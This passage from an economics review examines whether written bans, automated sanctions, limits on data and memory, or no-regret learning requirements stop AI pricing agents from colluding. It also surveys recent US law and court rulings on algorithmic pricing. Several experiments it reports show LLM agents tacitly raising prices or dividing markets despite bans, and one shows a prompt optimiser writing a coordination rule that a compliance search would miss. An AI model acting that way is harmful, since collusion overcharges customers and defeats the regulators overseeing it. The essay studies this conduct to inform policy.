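The last condition replaced the constitution with published rules and automatic sanctions. Each round, a program checked the public record for four signs: firms changing output in the same direction at once, outputs staying unusually close together, high concentration, and high specialisation. When a sign passed its threshold, the program opened a case, and a second program moved the firm up a scale of sanctions: a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of \$200. A suspended firm produced nothing for a fixed period,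 such as five rounds. Firms could regain good standing by producing less concentrated output for a few rounds. Every prompt included a notice with the firm's status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

The sanctions are meant to make the probability of detection times the expected loss at least as large as the gain from coordinating. With complete market division at the monopoly price, each firm would earn \$1,800 a round instead of \$1,444, a gain of \$356. A fine at the lowest rate would be \$630, so it would cancel the gain if it were imposed in about 56 percent of rounds. At the top rate, fines in 20 percent of rounds would be enough.

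Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of models from xAI, OpenAI and Google. The mean tiers were:

| Sellers | No rule | Constitution | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
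| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Half of the runs without a rule were severe, compared with 44.4 percent with the constitution and 5.6 percent with sanctions. The constitution seems to have helped Grok and made GPT-5 Mini worse, but with 15 runs each, a difference smaller than about 0.8 could plausibly be due to chance. The sanctions lowered the tier in every pairing by punishing firms. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

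Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. But their comparison isn't quite fair to the written ban. The notices in the sanctions condition also told firms to "diversify across commodities", which is what the tiers reward, and told them each round how they were doing. A condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the penalties from that of better instructions. The experimenters also used pilot runs to choose their fine schedule, discarding versions that failed to reduce severe cases, whereas the constitution was a single fixed text.

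The constitution may also have been impossible to follow. It required agents to maximise their own firm's profit but forbade them to specialise and leave other products to competitors. If a firm's rival makes 80 units of its own cheaper product and 5 of the other, the firm's most profitable reply in a single round is 57.5 units of its cheaper product and 10 of the other. That reply alone is specialised enough to count as severe, so an agent in this position has to break one of the two instructions.

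Another problem is that the tiers depend on who makes what and leave out what customers pay. In the experiment that this one replicates, Lin and colleagues found firms settling at roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each favoring a different product, the run is classed as severe. But 85 units of each product are then on sale at \$57.50, which is less than customers would pay under competition, and the firms earn almost exactly the competitive profit. The experiment is good evidence that sanctions reduce market division and that this particular text did not, but it is weaker evidence about harm to customers.

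### Prices close to cost

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, got a very different result when they simply told agents to avoid collusion, without specifying how. The sellers were GPT-5-mini agents in the price-setting duopoly described earlier, with a competitive price of 1.473, a monopoly price of 1.925 and a unit cost of 1. "Patient" agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and "short-sighted" agents had 0. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had five runs.

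| Sellers | Average price without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| Two short-sighted | 1.046 | 1.033 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.999 | 1.052 |
| One with, one without access to the rival's past prices | 2.087 | 1.444 |

For two patient sellers, the instruction not to coordinate lowered prices from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. Without the instruction, the sellers charged 2.312, far more than a monopolist would. If both charged exactly that price, each would earn about 23.9, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. With the instruction, each earned about 2.2.

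Short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents priced just as low without a ban, so the ban seems to have made patient agents behave like short-sighted ones. GPT-5-mini may price so low because textbooks often introduce price competition with two identical products, where undercutting continues until price equals cost. In this market buyers see the products as different, so competition should only push the price down to 1.473. Two short-sighted agents using DeepSeek, the open-source model in Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, settled at 1.472, so pricing well below the competitive level seems to be specific to GPT-5-mini.

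At a price of 1.044, no one could accuse the sellers of keeping prices high, but they aren't pricing competitively either. At the competitive price, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. Here, either seller could raise its price to about 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.044 and earn 7.8 instead of 2.2. An agent that set its price independently, with its owner's profit in mind, would find that increase, so these agents gave up most of their ordinary business sense along with coordination.

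The ban might not last, because an owner who loses nine-tenths of the competitive profit has a strong reason to delete the instruction. A seller with rent to pay might go out of business before deleting it. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that an enforcer may be unable to verify that it is there.

### A ban followed by higher prices

The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studies the same duopoly with a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 rounds. The standard prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The prompt with the ban added that it was "also imperative" to avoid intentional and tacit collusion. In two other versions, the experimenters added either Wikipedia's description of how cartels work or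 a warning that fines could be catastrophic for the business. They later repeated these tests with OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4.

| Model and instruction | Average price | Price index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek: maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| with ban | 1.900 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| with ban and description of cartels | 2.068 | 1.32 | 0.01 |
| with ban and warning of fines | 1.957 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
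| told to collude | 1.782 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4: maximise profit | 1.554 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| with ban | 1.474 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Profit gain is a misleading measure of how the ban affected collusion in the small model. It fell by more than half, while the price index more than doubled over the same runs, from 0.43 to 0.94. Customers paid nearly the monopoly price, and on average they paid more than when the experimenters told the agents to collude.

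Two sellers who both held their price at 1.90 would each earn 33.7. The agents earned 24.4, so they must have set uneven or erratic prices. The position paper attributes this to the extra instructions, which it says made the agent less rational. The results varied a lot between runs. Based on the reported 95 percent intervals, the rise in price is probably real, but the fall in profit could be chance.

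The small model's responses to other instructions support the view that it is bad at following orders about prices. When the experimenters told it only to maximise demand for the product, its average price rose to 1.839 and its sales fell from 43.5 units a round to 35.9. When they told it to minimise the market price, it charged 1.318, still well above cost. We therefore can't conclude much about bans from this model's behaviour.

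The experimenters also tried telling the agent that the government was monitoring it for collusion. The average price was 1.619 with a notice that the government was watching its behaviour, 1.716 with a notice about its thoughts, and 1.566 (a price index of 0.21) with both. The combined notice did better than the ban, although most of these differences are within the noise. Among agents whose prompt hinted that they should cooperate with the competitor, the notice about thoughts instead raised the profit gain from 0.32 to 0.62.

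The written ban worked most clearly on GPT-5.4. With the ban, its average price was within a fraction of a cent of the competitive price, and the description of cartels and the warning about fines changed nothing. But the experimenters began every run with a made-up round in which both prices were within five cents of the competitive level. GPT-5.4's price drifted upwards from there without the ban and stayed there with it, which an agent can achieve by leaving its price roughly unchanged. Starting the runs at 1.80 would be a harder test, because the agent would have to identify the starting price as too high and find a lower one.

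### Why the results differ

Differences in model capability fit the position paper's results but not those of the other two experiments. In the position paper, with the same market and wording, a weak model made things worse and a strong one priced competitively. In the other two, the same model, GPT-5-mini, responded differently to a ban in each market. It dropped its price almost to cost in the price-setting duopoly, while its mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 in the quantity-setting market. Even if that rise was chance, the model showed no sign there of the strong compliance that Keppo and colleagues saw.

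Stronger models are not necessarily easier to talk into competing, either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) covers nine model families under an ordinary prompt and one that framed the task more competitively without banning anything. On a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median above 1 with both prompts. The competitive framing lowered GPT-5's upper quartile from 1.02 to 0.48. *Faithful yet Collusive* describes GPT-5's usual price level as largely unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with its median of 0.54 under the ordinary prompt, since three-quarters of rounds were below 0.48 under the competitive one. Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, lowered its prices even further than GPT-5-mini and priced below cost for most of its runs under the competitive framing.

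The type of market probably matters too, because "do not divide the market" is a much harder instruction to carry out than "do not keep the price high". In the price-setting duopoly, an agent that wants to compete harder knows it has to lower its price, though it may lower it too far. In the quantity-setting market, firms would specialise somewhat even if they were competing, because each has a product it can make more cheaply. An agent has to judge how much specialisation is too much, without knowing the demand formula and while its rival is specialising as well.

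Some of the disagreement comes from how compliance was measured. The ban on the small DeepSeek model looks like a partial success if judged by profit, but it failed if judged by price. GPT-5-mini more than complied if judged by price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored the division of products, so their main result cannot show whether the constitution lowered prices. Total profit was 4 percent lower with the constitution than without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

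Wording is the hardest explanation to assess, because no experiment varied the ban's wording across several capable models and several markets. The low-price instructions of Fish and colleagues reminded the agent that undercutting sells more, which it can act on. With a ban, the agent knows what to avoid but has to find the alternative itself. That would help explain why the notices of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which included concrete advice to diversify, worked better than their constitution, but the notices also came with fines. In the position paper, a longer definition made no difference to GPT-5.4 and, if anything, confused the small model further. Garra also tried a warning in the prompt with DeepSeek-V3.1, and it reduced above-competitive pricing but didn't eliminate it.

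GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini both changed their prices sharply in response to a written ban, so the claim that such bans do not bind is too strong. But the same kind of ban has led to competitive prices, ruinous ones and near-monopoly ones, and an owner or regulator cannot predict which to expect without running the particular model in the particular market.

### Instructions tuned for profit

In the cases so far, a person wrote the prompt and left it unchanged. Many developers now let a second model improve an agent's instructions by reading records of the agent's performance and rewriting them accordingly. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tried this on two sellers that both ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

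The two sellers shared one set of extra instructions, which began empty. They played 30 rounds in each of four markets with different demand. The optimising model then read each seller's records in turn and revised the shared instructions to raise profit, and the sellers played again. Tian repeated this three times. Tian told the optimiser to give only general advice, without specific prices, and forbade it to turn the instructions into a channel for sharing secrets.

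The first revision told sellers to think about their price relative to competitors' prices instead of in absolute terms. The second added a policy of "ratcheting", which meant following competitors' prices when they drifted upwards and keeping the same discount or premium. The third told sellers to avoid charging exactly the same price as a rival, to avoid being the most expensive, and to stop experimenting once they had found a profitable position. Tian interprets these as coordination strategies, because stable discounts let prices rise in parallel and avoiding ties removes a source of conflict.

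Total profit did not change significantly over the three revisions. Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.03 for the final version against the original). The pattern held in four markets that the optimiser had not seen. The effect is modest and the experiment small, and much of the advice would suit an honest competitor. Many discount shops, for example, undercut the market leader by a steady margin. The set-up also helped the sellers to coordinate, because both received the same text from an optimiser whose goal was their combined profit. This is more like two shops buying their pricing agent from one supplier than two shops tuning their agents separately.

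Still, the optimiser produced the ratcheting rule without any instruction to collude. The ban on secret sharing did not prevent this, because the sellers needed no secrets. A compliance officer searching the final text for talk of cartels would find nothing. Tian did not start from a prompt that banned collusion, so we don't know whether such a ban would have steered the optimiser away from ratcheting, or whether the optimiser would have kept the ban and added the ratcheting rule anyway.

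## Limiting what agents may see and remember

Unlike a written ban, a limit on information works even if the agent neither understands it nor chooses to comply, because an agent cannot act on data it never receives. Suppose one seller in the duopoly cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66. To punish the cut, its rival has to see it, remember it until the next round, and charge less in response. The proposed rule would keep the rival from seeing or remembering the cut, so no punishment would follow. The undercutter would keep its extra profit, and both sellers should go on undercutting until they reach the competitive price of 1.473.

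The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues ended up close to the competitive price when they had no memory of past prices, roughly as this argument predicts.

### Four kinds of information ban

A rule could withhold rivals' private data, rivals' public prices, the agent's own memory, or pricing software that rivals share.

Private data matter because they can reveal secret price cuts. A landlord may advertise a rent of \$2,000 and then offer a free month, which competitors who see only the advertisement will not notice. If all the landlords in a city send their signed leases to one software company, the company's data will include that discount when it recommends rents to the others. A ban on pooling such data lets landlords discount secretly again, though everyone can still watch advertised rents.

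Withholding public prices would restrict agents much more than a ban on private data, which would not have affected the sellers in the simulated duopoly because they had no private data about each other. But even a seller that may not look at its rival's price can often work it out. A seller charging 1.925 sells 36.5 units a round while its rival charges the same, and about 22 once the rival drops to 1.66, so it can infer the price cut from the fall in its own sales. In a real market, sales also vary with the weather and the season, which makes the inference less certain, but no regulator could sensibly hide a shop's own sales from it. Hiding prices from only one side may not be enough either, since pairs in Keppo and colleagues' experiments in which one agent lacked its rival's past prices still charged 2.087 on average.

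Anyone banning memory has to decide how much an agent must forget, because any agent that learns from experience remembers something. Even a Q-learner that cannot recall past prices keeps an estimate of the value of each price it may charge, and it lowers the estimate for a high price after enough rounds of losing customers to a cheaper rival. The language-model agents of Fish and colleagues learned about demand from the record of past rounds in their prompts, so deleting that record would remove most of what they had learned about the market.

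A milder rule would let agents see rivals' prices only after a delay. Say that a seller learns of a cut $k$ rounds after it begins and then punishes it forever. The undercutter earns 41.17 in each of the $k$ rounds and 22.29 in every round after that. Keeping to 1.925 is at least as good as cutting when

$$\delta^k \;\ge\; \frac{41.17 - 33.75}{41.17 - 22.29} \approx 0.39.$$

If a round is a day and the delay is a year, sellers need only value a dollar of next year's profit at 39 cents today to sustain collusion. Nearly every business is more patient than that. A delay is more effective against collusion sustained by the brief punishments that the Q-learners learned, which lasted five to seven rounds. A seller that could undercut unnoticed for a few dozen rounds would gain more than it lost to the punishment.

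Memory limits can also fail because agents may not need threats to reach high prices. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites work in which Q-learners too simple to learn a punishment still reached high prices because of errors in their estimates.

If two sellers let one program set both their prices, it can charge 1.925 for both, as a single owner would, and neither seller has to watch or threaten the other. A ban on sharing software would stop this, but it would not affect sellers that run separate programs.

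### What American rules now forbid

Most American rules since 2025 concern private data, shared software, or both. The most detailed one came out of a lawsuit against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the market for such software. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice's complaint, alleges that competing landlords sent RealPage their signed rents, discounts and expected vacancies, and that its software used this pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

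Under the government's proposed judgment, RealPage must "cease using current or historical Unaffiliated Property Data in the Runtime Operation" of its pricing products. Unaffiliated property data are nonpublic data from other owners' buildings, and runtime operation is what the software does while generating rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, but the models may not estimate separate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage also may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. Any limit the software sets on how far a recommended rent can move must be the same for increases and decreases.

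The settlement still lets RealPage use public data, including the asking rents, discounts and vacancies that a landlord would mention to anyone who came to look at a flat. RealPage can therefore go on feeding competitors' advertised rents into its software. The government received eight public comments on these terms and stood by them in the Department of Justice's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved the settlement. The settlement does not bind other companies' pricing programs.

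An early version of California's Assembly Bill 325 (California Legislature, 2025) forbade any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". Legislators dropped that ban before passing the bill (Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025). The final text (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 16729*) bars people from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" "as part of a contract, combination in the form of ..." that restrains trade. It also bars anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*).

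Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes a definition under which an algorithm is "common" if two or more people use it and it "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". The definition does not distinguish private data from public prices, so two shops that each give the other's posted prices to the same language model might count as users of a common algorithm. But unless one shop coerces the other, a court would still need to find an agreement, so shops that merely watch each other's prices stay within the law.

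New York's law applies only to residential rents. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a landlord may not "knowingly or with reckless disregard set or adjust rental prices" on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord's use of such software as an unlawful agreement, even without proof of an understanding between landlords. It makes no exception for public data.

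A landlord whose own program copies two competitors' rents from their websites and recommends a rent might break New York's law if copying an advertised rent counts as collecting it "from" the competitor, which the text leaves open. A program that posts the rent directly, without recommending it to anyone, fits the law's definition poorly.

New York's ban on algorithmic rent pricing took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). RealPage sued, and a federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction, finding the company "marginally" likely to show that the law regulates constitutionally protected speech (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The injunction covers only part of the law. The state has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request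 (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, decided on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the Sherman Act's ban on agreements. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels accuse the hotels of fixing room rates through Rainmaker, a pricing program sold by Cendyn. They allege that the hotels continuously sent Rainmaker their private prices and occupancy figures, and accepted its recommended rates 90 percent of the time. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. This was unusual because casinos normally cut room rates to bring in more gamblers.

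A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no plausible agreement among the hotels. The appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that Cendyn may be "utilizing the collective pot of data to 'suggest' prices to each" hotel. Its opinion quotes another part of Maureen Ohlhausen's test, in which a guy named Bob collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tells them all what to charge. If Bob isn't allowed to do that, an algorithm probably isn't either. The judges assumed the guests' allegations were true for the appeal, but the guests still have to prove them.

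The ruling does not cover sellers that only watch each other. The judges repeat the established view that firms in a small market may keep prices high without an agreement. They also accept a warning against outlawing software just because a whole industry uses it. In 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the new ruling as a break with that decision. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees a consensus emerging that claims can proceed if plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled private data, but not otherwise.

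Except perhaps in New York housing, these rules would permit what the Q-learners and language-model agents did in the duopoly, because the agents decided separately and knew about each other only from posted prices and their own sales.

### Information that learning creates

A stricter rule could require agents to act independently, so that no useful information about one agent's choices reaches another by any route. Hartline and colleagues prove that good learning algorithms cannot always meet this rule.

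Their argument uses two kinds of regret. External regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action every time. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each action, every time it played that action, with the best single substitute. A seller has swap regret if it would have earned more by charging 1.60 every time it charged 1.80. An agent with no swap regret has made full use of the information behind its choices.

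An agent has negative external regret when it has earned more than any fixed action would have. It can only do this by varying its actions in step with what others are doing. Hartline and colleagues call the information behind this extra profit valuable, and ask whether agents can learn to play well without producing such information.

They define an information-value-free equilibrium as a joint pattern of play with no valuable information in it. Let $\tau$ give the frequency of each pair of actions $a$, and let $u_i$ be the payoff of agent $i$. Two conditions must hold for each agent:

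$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[u_i(a)\mid a_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\mid a_i\big] \quad \text{for every action } a_i \text{ it plays and every alternative } a_i'$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[u_i(a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\big] \quad \text{for some fixed action } a_i^*$$

The first condition, which defines a correlated equilibrium, is that an agent has no swap regret. The second is that some fixed action would have served the agent at least as well as the actions it took. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both, because its players choose independently. Someone who knows all the payoffs in advance can quickly compute an information-value-free equilibrium.

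Learning agents can fail to reach an information-value-free equilibrium. The theorem concerns an agent with no swap regret that plays against a "smooth" learner, meaning one that moves only gradually towards a slightly better action. Several standard methods are smooth, including multiplicative weights and online gradient ascent. For each length of play, Hartline and colleagues construct a game in which the agents' record stays a fixed distance away from every information-value-free equilibrium. This distance does not shrink as the length of play grows.

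A simplified version of the proof replaces the second learner with a state of the world that changes once. The agent has three actions, with these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose state 1 lasts for 500 rounds and state 2 for another 500. Playing action 1 throughout loses 250, and playing either action 2 or action 3 throughout earns zero, so the best fixed action earns nothing.

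An agent with no swap regret earns at least 250. It must play action 1 in the first half, which earns it 250, because it can't rule out that state 1 will continue. After the change it can stay with action 1 for at most 250 rounds. If it stayed longer, its total from action 1 would fall below zero, and it would have done better playing action 3 in every round where it played action 1. It has to play action 2 for the remaining 250 rounds or more, because action 3 earns less in state 2. The agent therefore beats every fixed action by at least a quarter of a unit per round by following the state.

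In the full proof, the changing state is the second learner's slow drift from one action to another, and the first agent profits by following that drift. Neither agent can observe the other's actions. Each learns only what its own possible actions would have earned, so information passes between them through their payoffs, much as a fall in sales reveals a rival's price cut.

Hartline and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would be counterproductive because it could exclude algorithms that find competitive prices, which also have to follow the market. This is a strong objection to a rule that demands complete independence, but the rules in force demand much less. Hartline and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms, but neither law bans them completely or stops a seller from learning from its own profits. They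 favour closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information, which is close to what the RealPage settlement provides.

The theorem also relies on specially constructed games, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. They cite models of price competition and auctions in which the same families of learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium. We therefore don't know how often real pricing agents would have this problem. Valuable information also doesn't necessarily hurt customers, since a seller uses it when following a rival's price downwards.

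### What a ban costs and how to check it

Hiding public prices from agents would harm honest sellers the most. Even a seller that cares only about the current round should cut its price when its rival does, and it will be slow to do so if it cannot see the rival's price. It also cannot easily calculate what it would have earned at prices it did not try, and Asker and colleagues found that learning from such calculations affects whether programs end up at competitive or high prices. Hiding public prices could therefore leave customers paying more.

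Banning the exchange of private data does less harm. The Third Circuit saw "rarely legitimate business justifications" for giving competitors the benefit of such data in circumstances like those the hotel guests allege. Some uses are honest, however. A new apartment block has no past leases to help estimate demand. If its landlord has no comparable building, the RealPage settlement lets the software use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until the block has two years of records. Better forecasts can also make coordination harder. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, whose research the Third Circuit's opinion cites, found that better forecasts make firms more tempted to undercut when customers seem willing to pay high prices. But sellers can often improve their forecasts without seeing one another's leases.

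A major advantage of a data ban is that an inspector can check compliance without knowing the competitive price. Deciding whether a rent is too high requires knowing costs and demand, but an inspector can find out whether a program used a competitor's leases by tracing where its data came from. The RealPage settlement provides for a monitor, normally for three years, who can inspect the company's code and obtain documents on how it trains its models and whether it uses nonpublic data. RealPage must also retrain its models on permitted data, because deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

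Checking compliance with a ban on seeing public prices or keeping memory would be harder, especially for language-model agents. If an agent receives only a prompt, an inspector can read everything it saw that round. If it can search the web or keep its own notes, it could look up a rival's price and save it for later, so the inspector would need a record of every search and every file. Even a complete record would not rule out the agent inferring a rival's price from the seller's own sales.

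## Requiring a way of learning that cannot sustain high prices

Hartline, Wang and Zhang warned that a complete ban on information passing between agents could exclude learners with no swap regret. A different proposal would require sellers to use such learners. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) argues for this requirement because a seller can comply whatever its rivals do, the software is not demanding to run, and sellers stay free to use what they know about the market.

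The proposal revives an order that Turner thought no seller could follow, which was to set prices as though rivals will not react. To calculate regret, one holds the rival's past prices fixed and works out how much more other prices would have earned. If both sellers in the duopoly always charge 1.925, each has a regret of 7.42 a round, because undercutting to 1.66 would have earned that much more. The rival would probably have responded to the cut, but the calculation leaves that out. Although a manager can hardly forget that rivals react, a program can ignore their reactions because its designer decides what it learns from.

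### Two measures of regret

Let $p_i^t$ be the price that seller $i$ charges in round $t$, $p_{-i}^t$ its rival's price, and $u_i$ its profit. After $T$ rounds, external regret is

$$R^{\text{ext}}_T = \max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(p,\,p_{-i}^t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(p_i^t,\,p_{-i}^t)$$

and swap regret is

$$R^{\text{swap}}_T = \max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i\big(f(p_i^t),\,p_{-i}^t\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(p_i^t,\,p_{-i}^t).$$

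Here $p$ is a single fixed price, and $f$ is a replacement rule that assigns a substitute to each price. Regret vanishes if $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero as play goes on. A no-regret learner is a program that achieves this whatever its rivals do. Replacing every price with the same one is a replacement rule, so a seller with no swap regret also has no external regret, but not the reverse.

An eight-round example separates the two measures. Two sellers have no costs. One buyer arrives each round and takes the cheaper offer, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. Their prices always match:

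| Price both charge | Rounds | Profit of each seller per round | Profit from charging a cent less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.99 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.00 | 7.99 |
| Average over eight rounds | | 1.25 | 2.49 |

No fixed price would have earned the seller as much as the 1.25 a round it averaged. A price of 0.99 would have won the buyer in all eight rounds and earned 0.99 a round. A price of 1.99 would have won four rounds, 3.99 two and 7.99 one, and each would have averaged just under 1.00. External regret is therefore nil (about −0.25 a round). But if the seller had cut each of its prices by one cent, it would have earned 2.49 a round, so its swap regret is about 1.24 a round.

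A rule requiring only no external regret would permit this pattern, even though the buyer pays 2.50 on average and competition would have brought the price down to a cent or two. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that, for two sellers with equal costs and any demand that does not rise with price, some pattern without external regret gives each seller at least 3.4 percent of monopoly profit. For several common demand functions, they calculate that the most profitable such pattern yields roughly 37 percent. The profits from these patterns shrink quickly as sellers are added and are negligible with more than five.

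Maiti and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that some pair of no-external-regret learners can sustain high prices, not that a typical pair will. One could build such a pair by having each program follow a shared price schedule and switch to a standard learning method if the other departs from it. The owners would have to arrange this in advance, which the law already forbids.

### Why no swap regret means competitive prices

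Suppose the two prices from each past round are written on a card, one card is drawn at random, and each seller is told only its own price. The deck is a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game if neither seller can expect to gain by charging a price other than the one it is told. The most a seller could expect to gain by deviating is exactly its swap regret per round, so as this regret approaches zero for both sellers, their record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Having no external regret guarantees only that a seller can't expect to gain by committing to a fixed price before it is told the price on the card. This weaker condition defines a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the eight-round pattern meets it.

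Suppose that the highest price on any card is 8. A seller that hears "8" knows that its rival is charging 8 or less. If the rival charges less, the seller earns nothing. If the rival also charges 8, they split the sale, and the seller could have won all of it by charging 7.99. (If the rival never charges 8 when the seller hears "8", even a price of one cent is better than 8.) So no correlated equilibrium can include a price of 8. The same argument rules out 7.99, then 7.98, and so on, until it stops at two cents, where undercutting a tie no longer raises profit. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove this for a market with fixed demand, and Maiti and colleagues prove a similar result for any demand that does not rise with price.

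The argument also works in the duopoly with differentiated products, though in larger steps. If neither seller ever charges more than 1.925, neither has a reason to charge more than 1.66, the best reply to 1.925. Repeating this step lowers the upper bound to about 1.55, then 1.51, then 1.49, with a limit of 1.473. The same reasoning from below rules out lower prices, so the competitive price of 1.473 is the only correlated equilibrium.

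These results require both sellers to have vanishing swap regret. A later section covers markets where only some sellers comply. The results also assume that today's price does not affect tomorrow's demand. Only the overall record of prices converges, so prices may keep cycling from round to round. The simplest version assumes that sellers have equal costs. Maiti and colleagues prove that when one of two no-swap-regret learners has lower costs, the higher-cost seller's profit goes to zero. In their simulations, prices could fall well below that seller's cost.

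Hartline prefers correlated equilibrium to Nash equilibrium as the standard of competition, partly because computing a Nash equilibrium can be intractable, so a regulator could not fairly require programs to find one. Correlated equilibrium also allows for honest sellers acting on related information, such as the same wholesale price.

In practice, learners with only the weaker guarantee often compete too. Many standard methods are "mean-based": they rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly below the best. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two mean-based no-regret learners end up at competitive prices in the market with fixed demand and identical products. With 20 prices, the number of rounds their proof allows for this has more than 78 digits, but simulations are much faster. When Bichler and colleagues matched seven learners over ten million rounds, 20 of the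 21 markets without the method UCB ended in the competitive region, as did five of the seven with it. UCB keeps regret low when payoffs come from a fixed random source, but a rival that is also learning changes the payoffs over time. A mandate would therefore have to require a guarantee that holds against any rival.

### A rival that never reacts

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied what happens when one seller uses a no-regret learner and the other looks for a profitable way to price against it. In their market, sellers have no costs, and each round one buyer takes the cheaper offer if its price is at most 1.

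Suppose the rival picks a random price between 0 and 1 every round, whatever the learner does. A learner that charges $p$ makes the sale when the rival's price is higher, so it earns $p(1-p)$ on average. This is largest at 0.5, because the rival's price is high so often that the learner would earn less by charging less. A no-regret learner must therefore end up charging about 0.5 nearly all the time, which earns it about 0.25 a round. The rival makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns about 0.125 a round. The buyer pays about 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

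The rival can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose it charges at least $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for every $p$ from 0.37 up to 1. As in the eight-round example, doubling the price halves how often the rival charges that much or more. The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in this range, and if the rival is slightly more likely to charge the top price, the learner's best choice is a price just below 1. The learner sells in about 37 percent of rounds at nearly the monopoly price, and the rival sells in the rest at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average, about three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found these profits by computation for lists of up to 200 prices. Their proof for longer lists gives a much weaker result, guaranteeing the rival only about 1 percent of monopoly revenue from purely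 random pricing.

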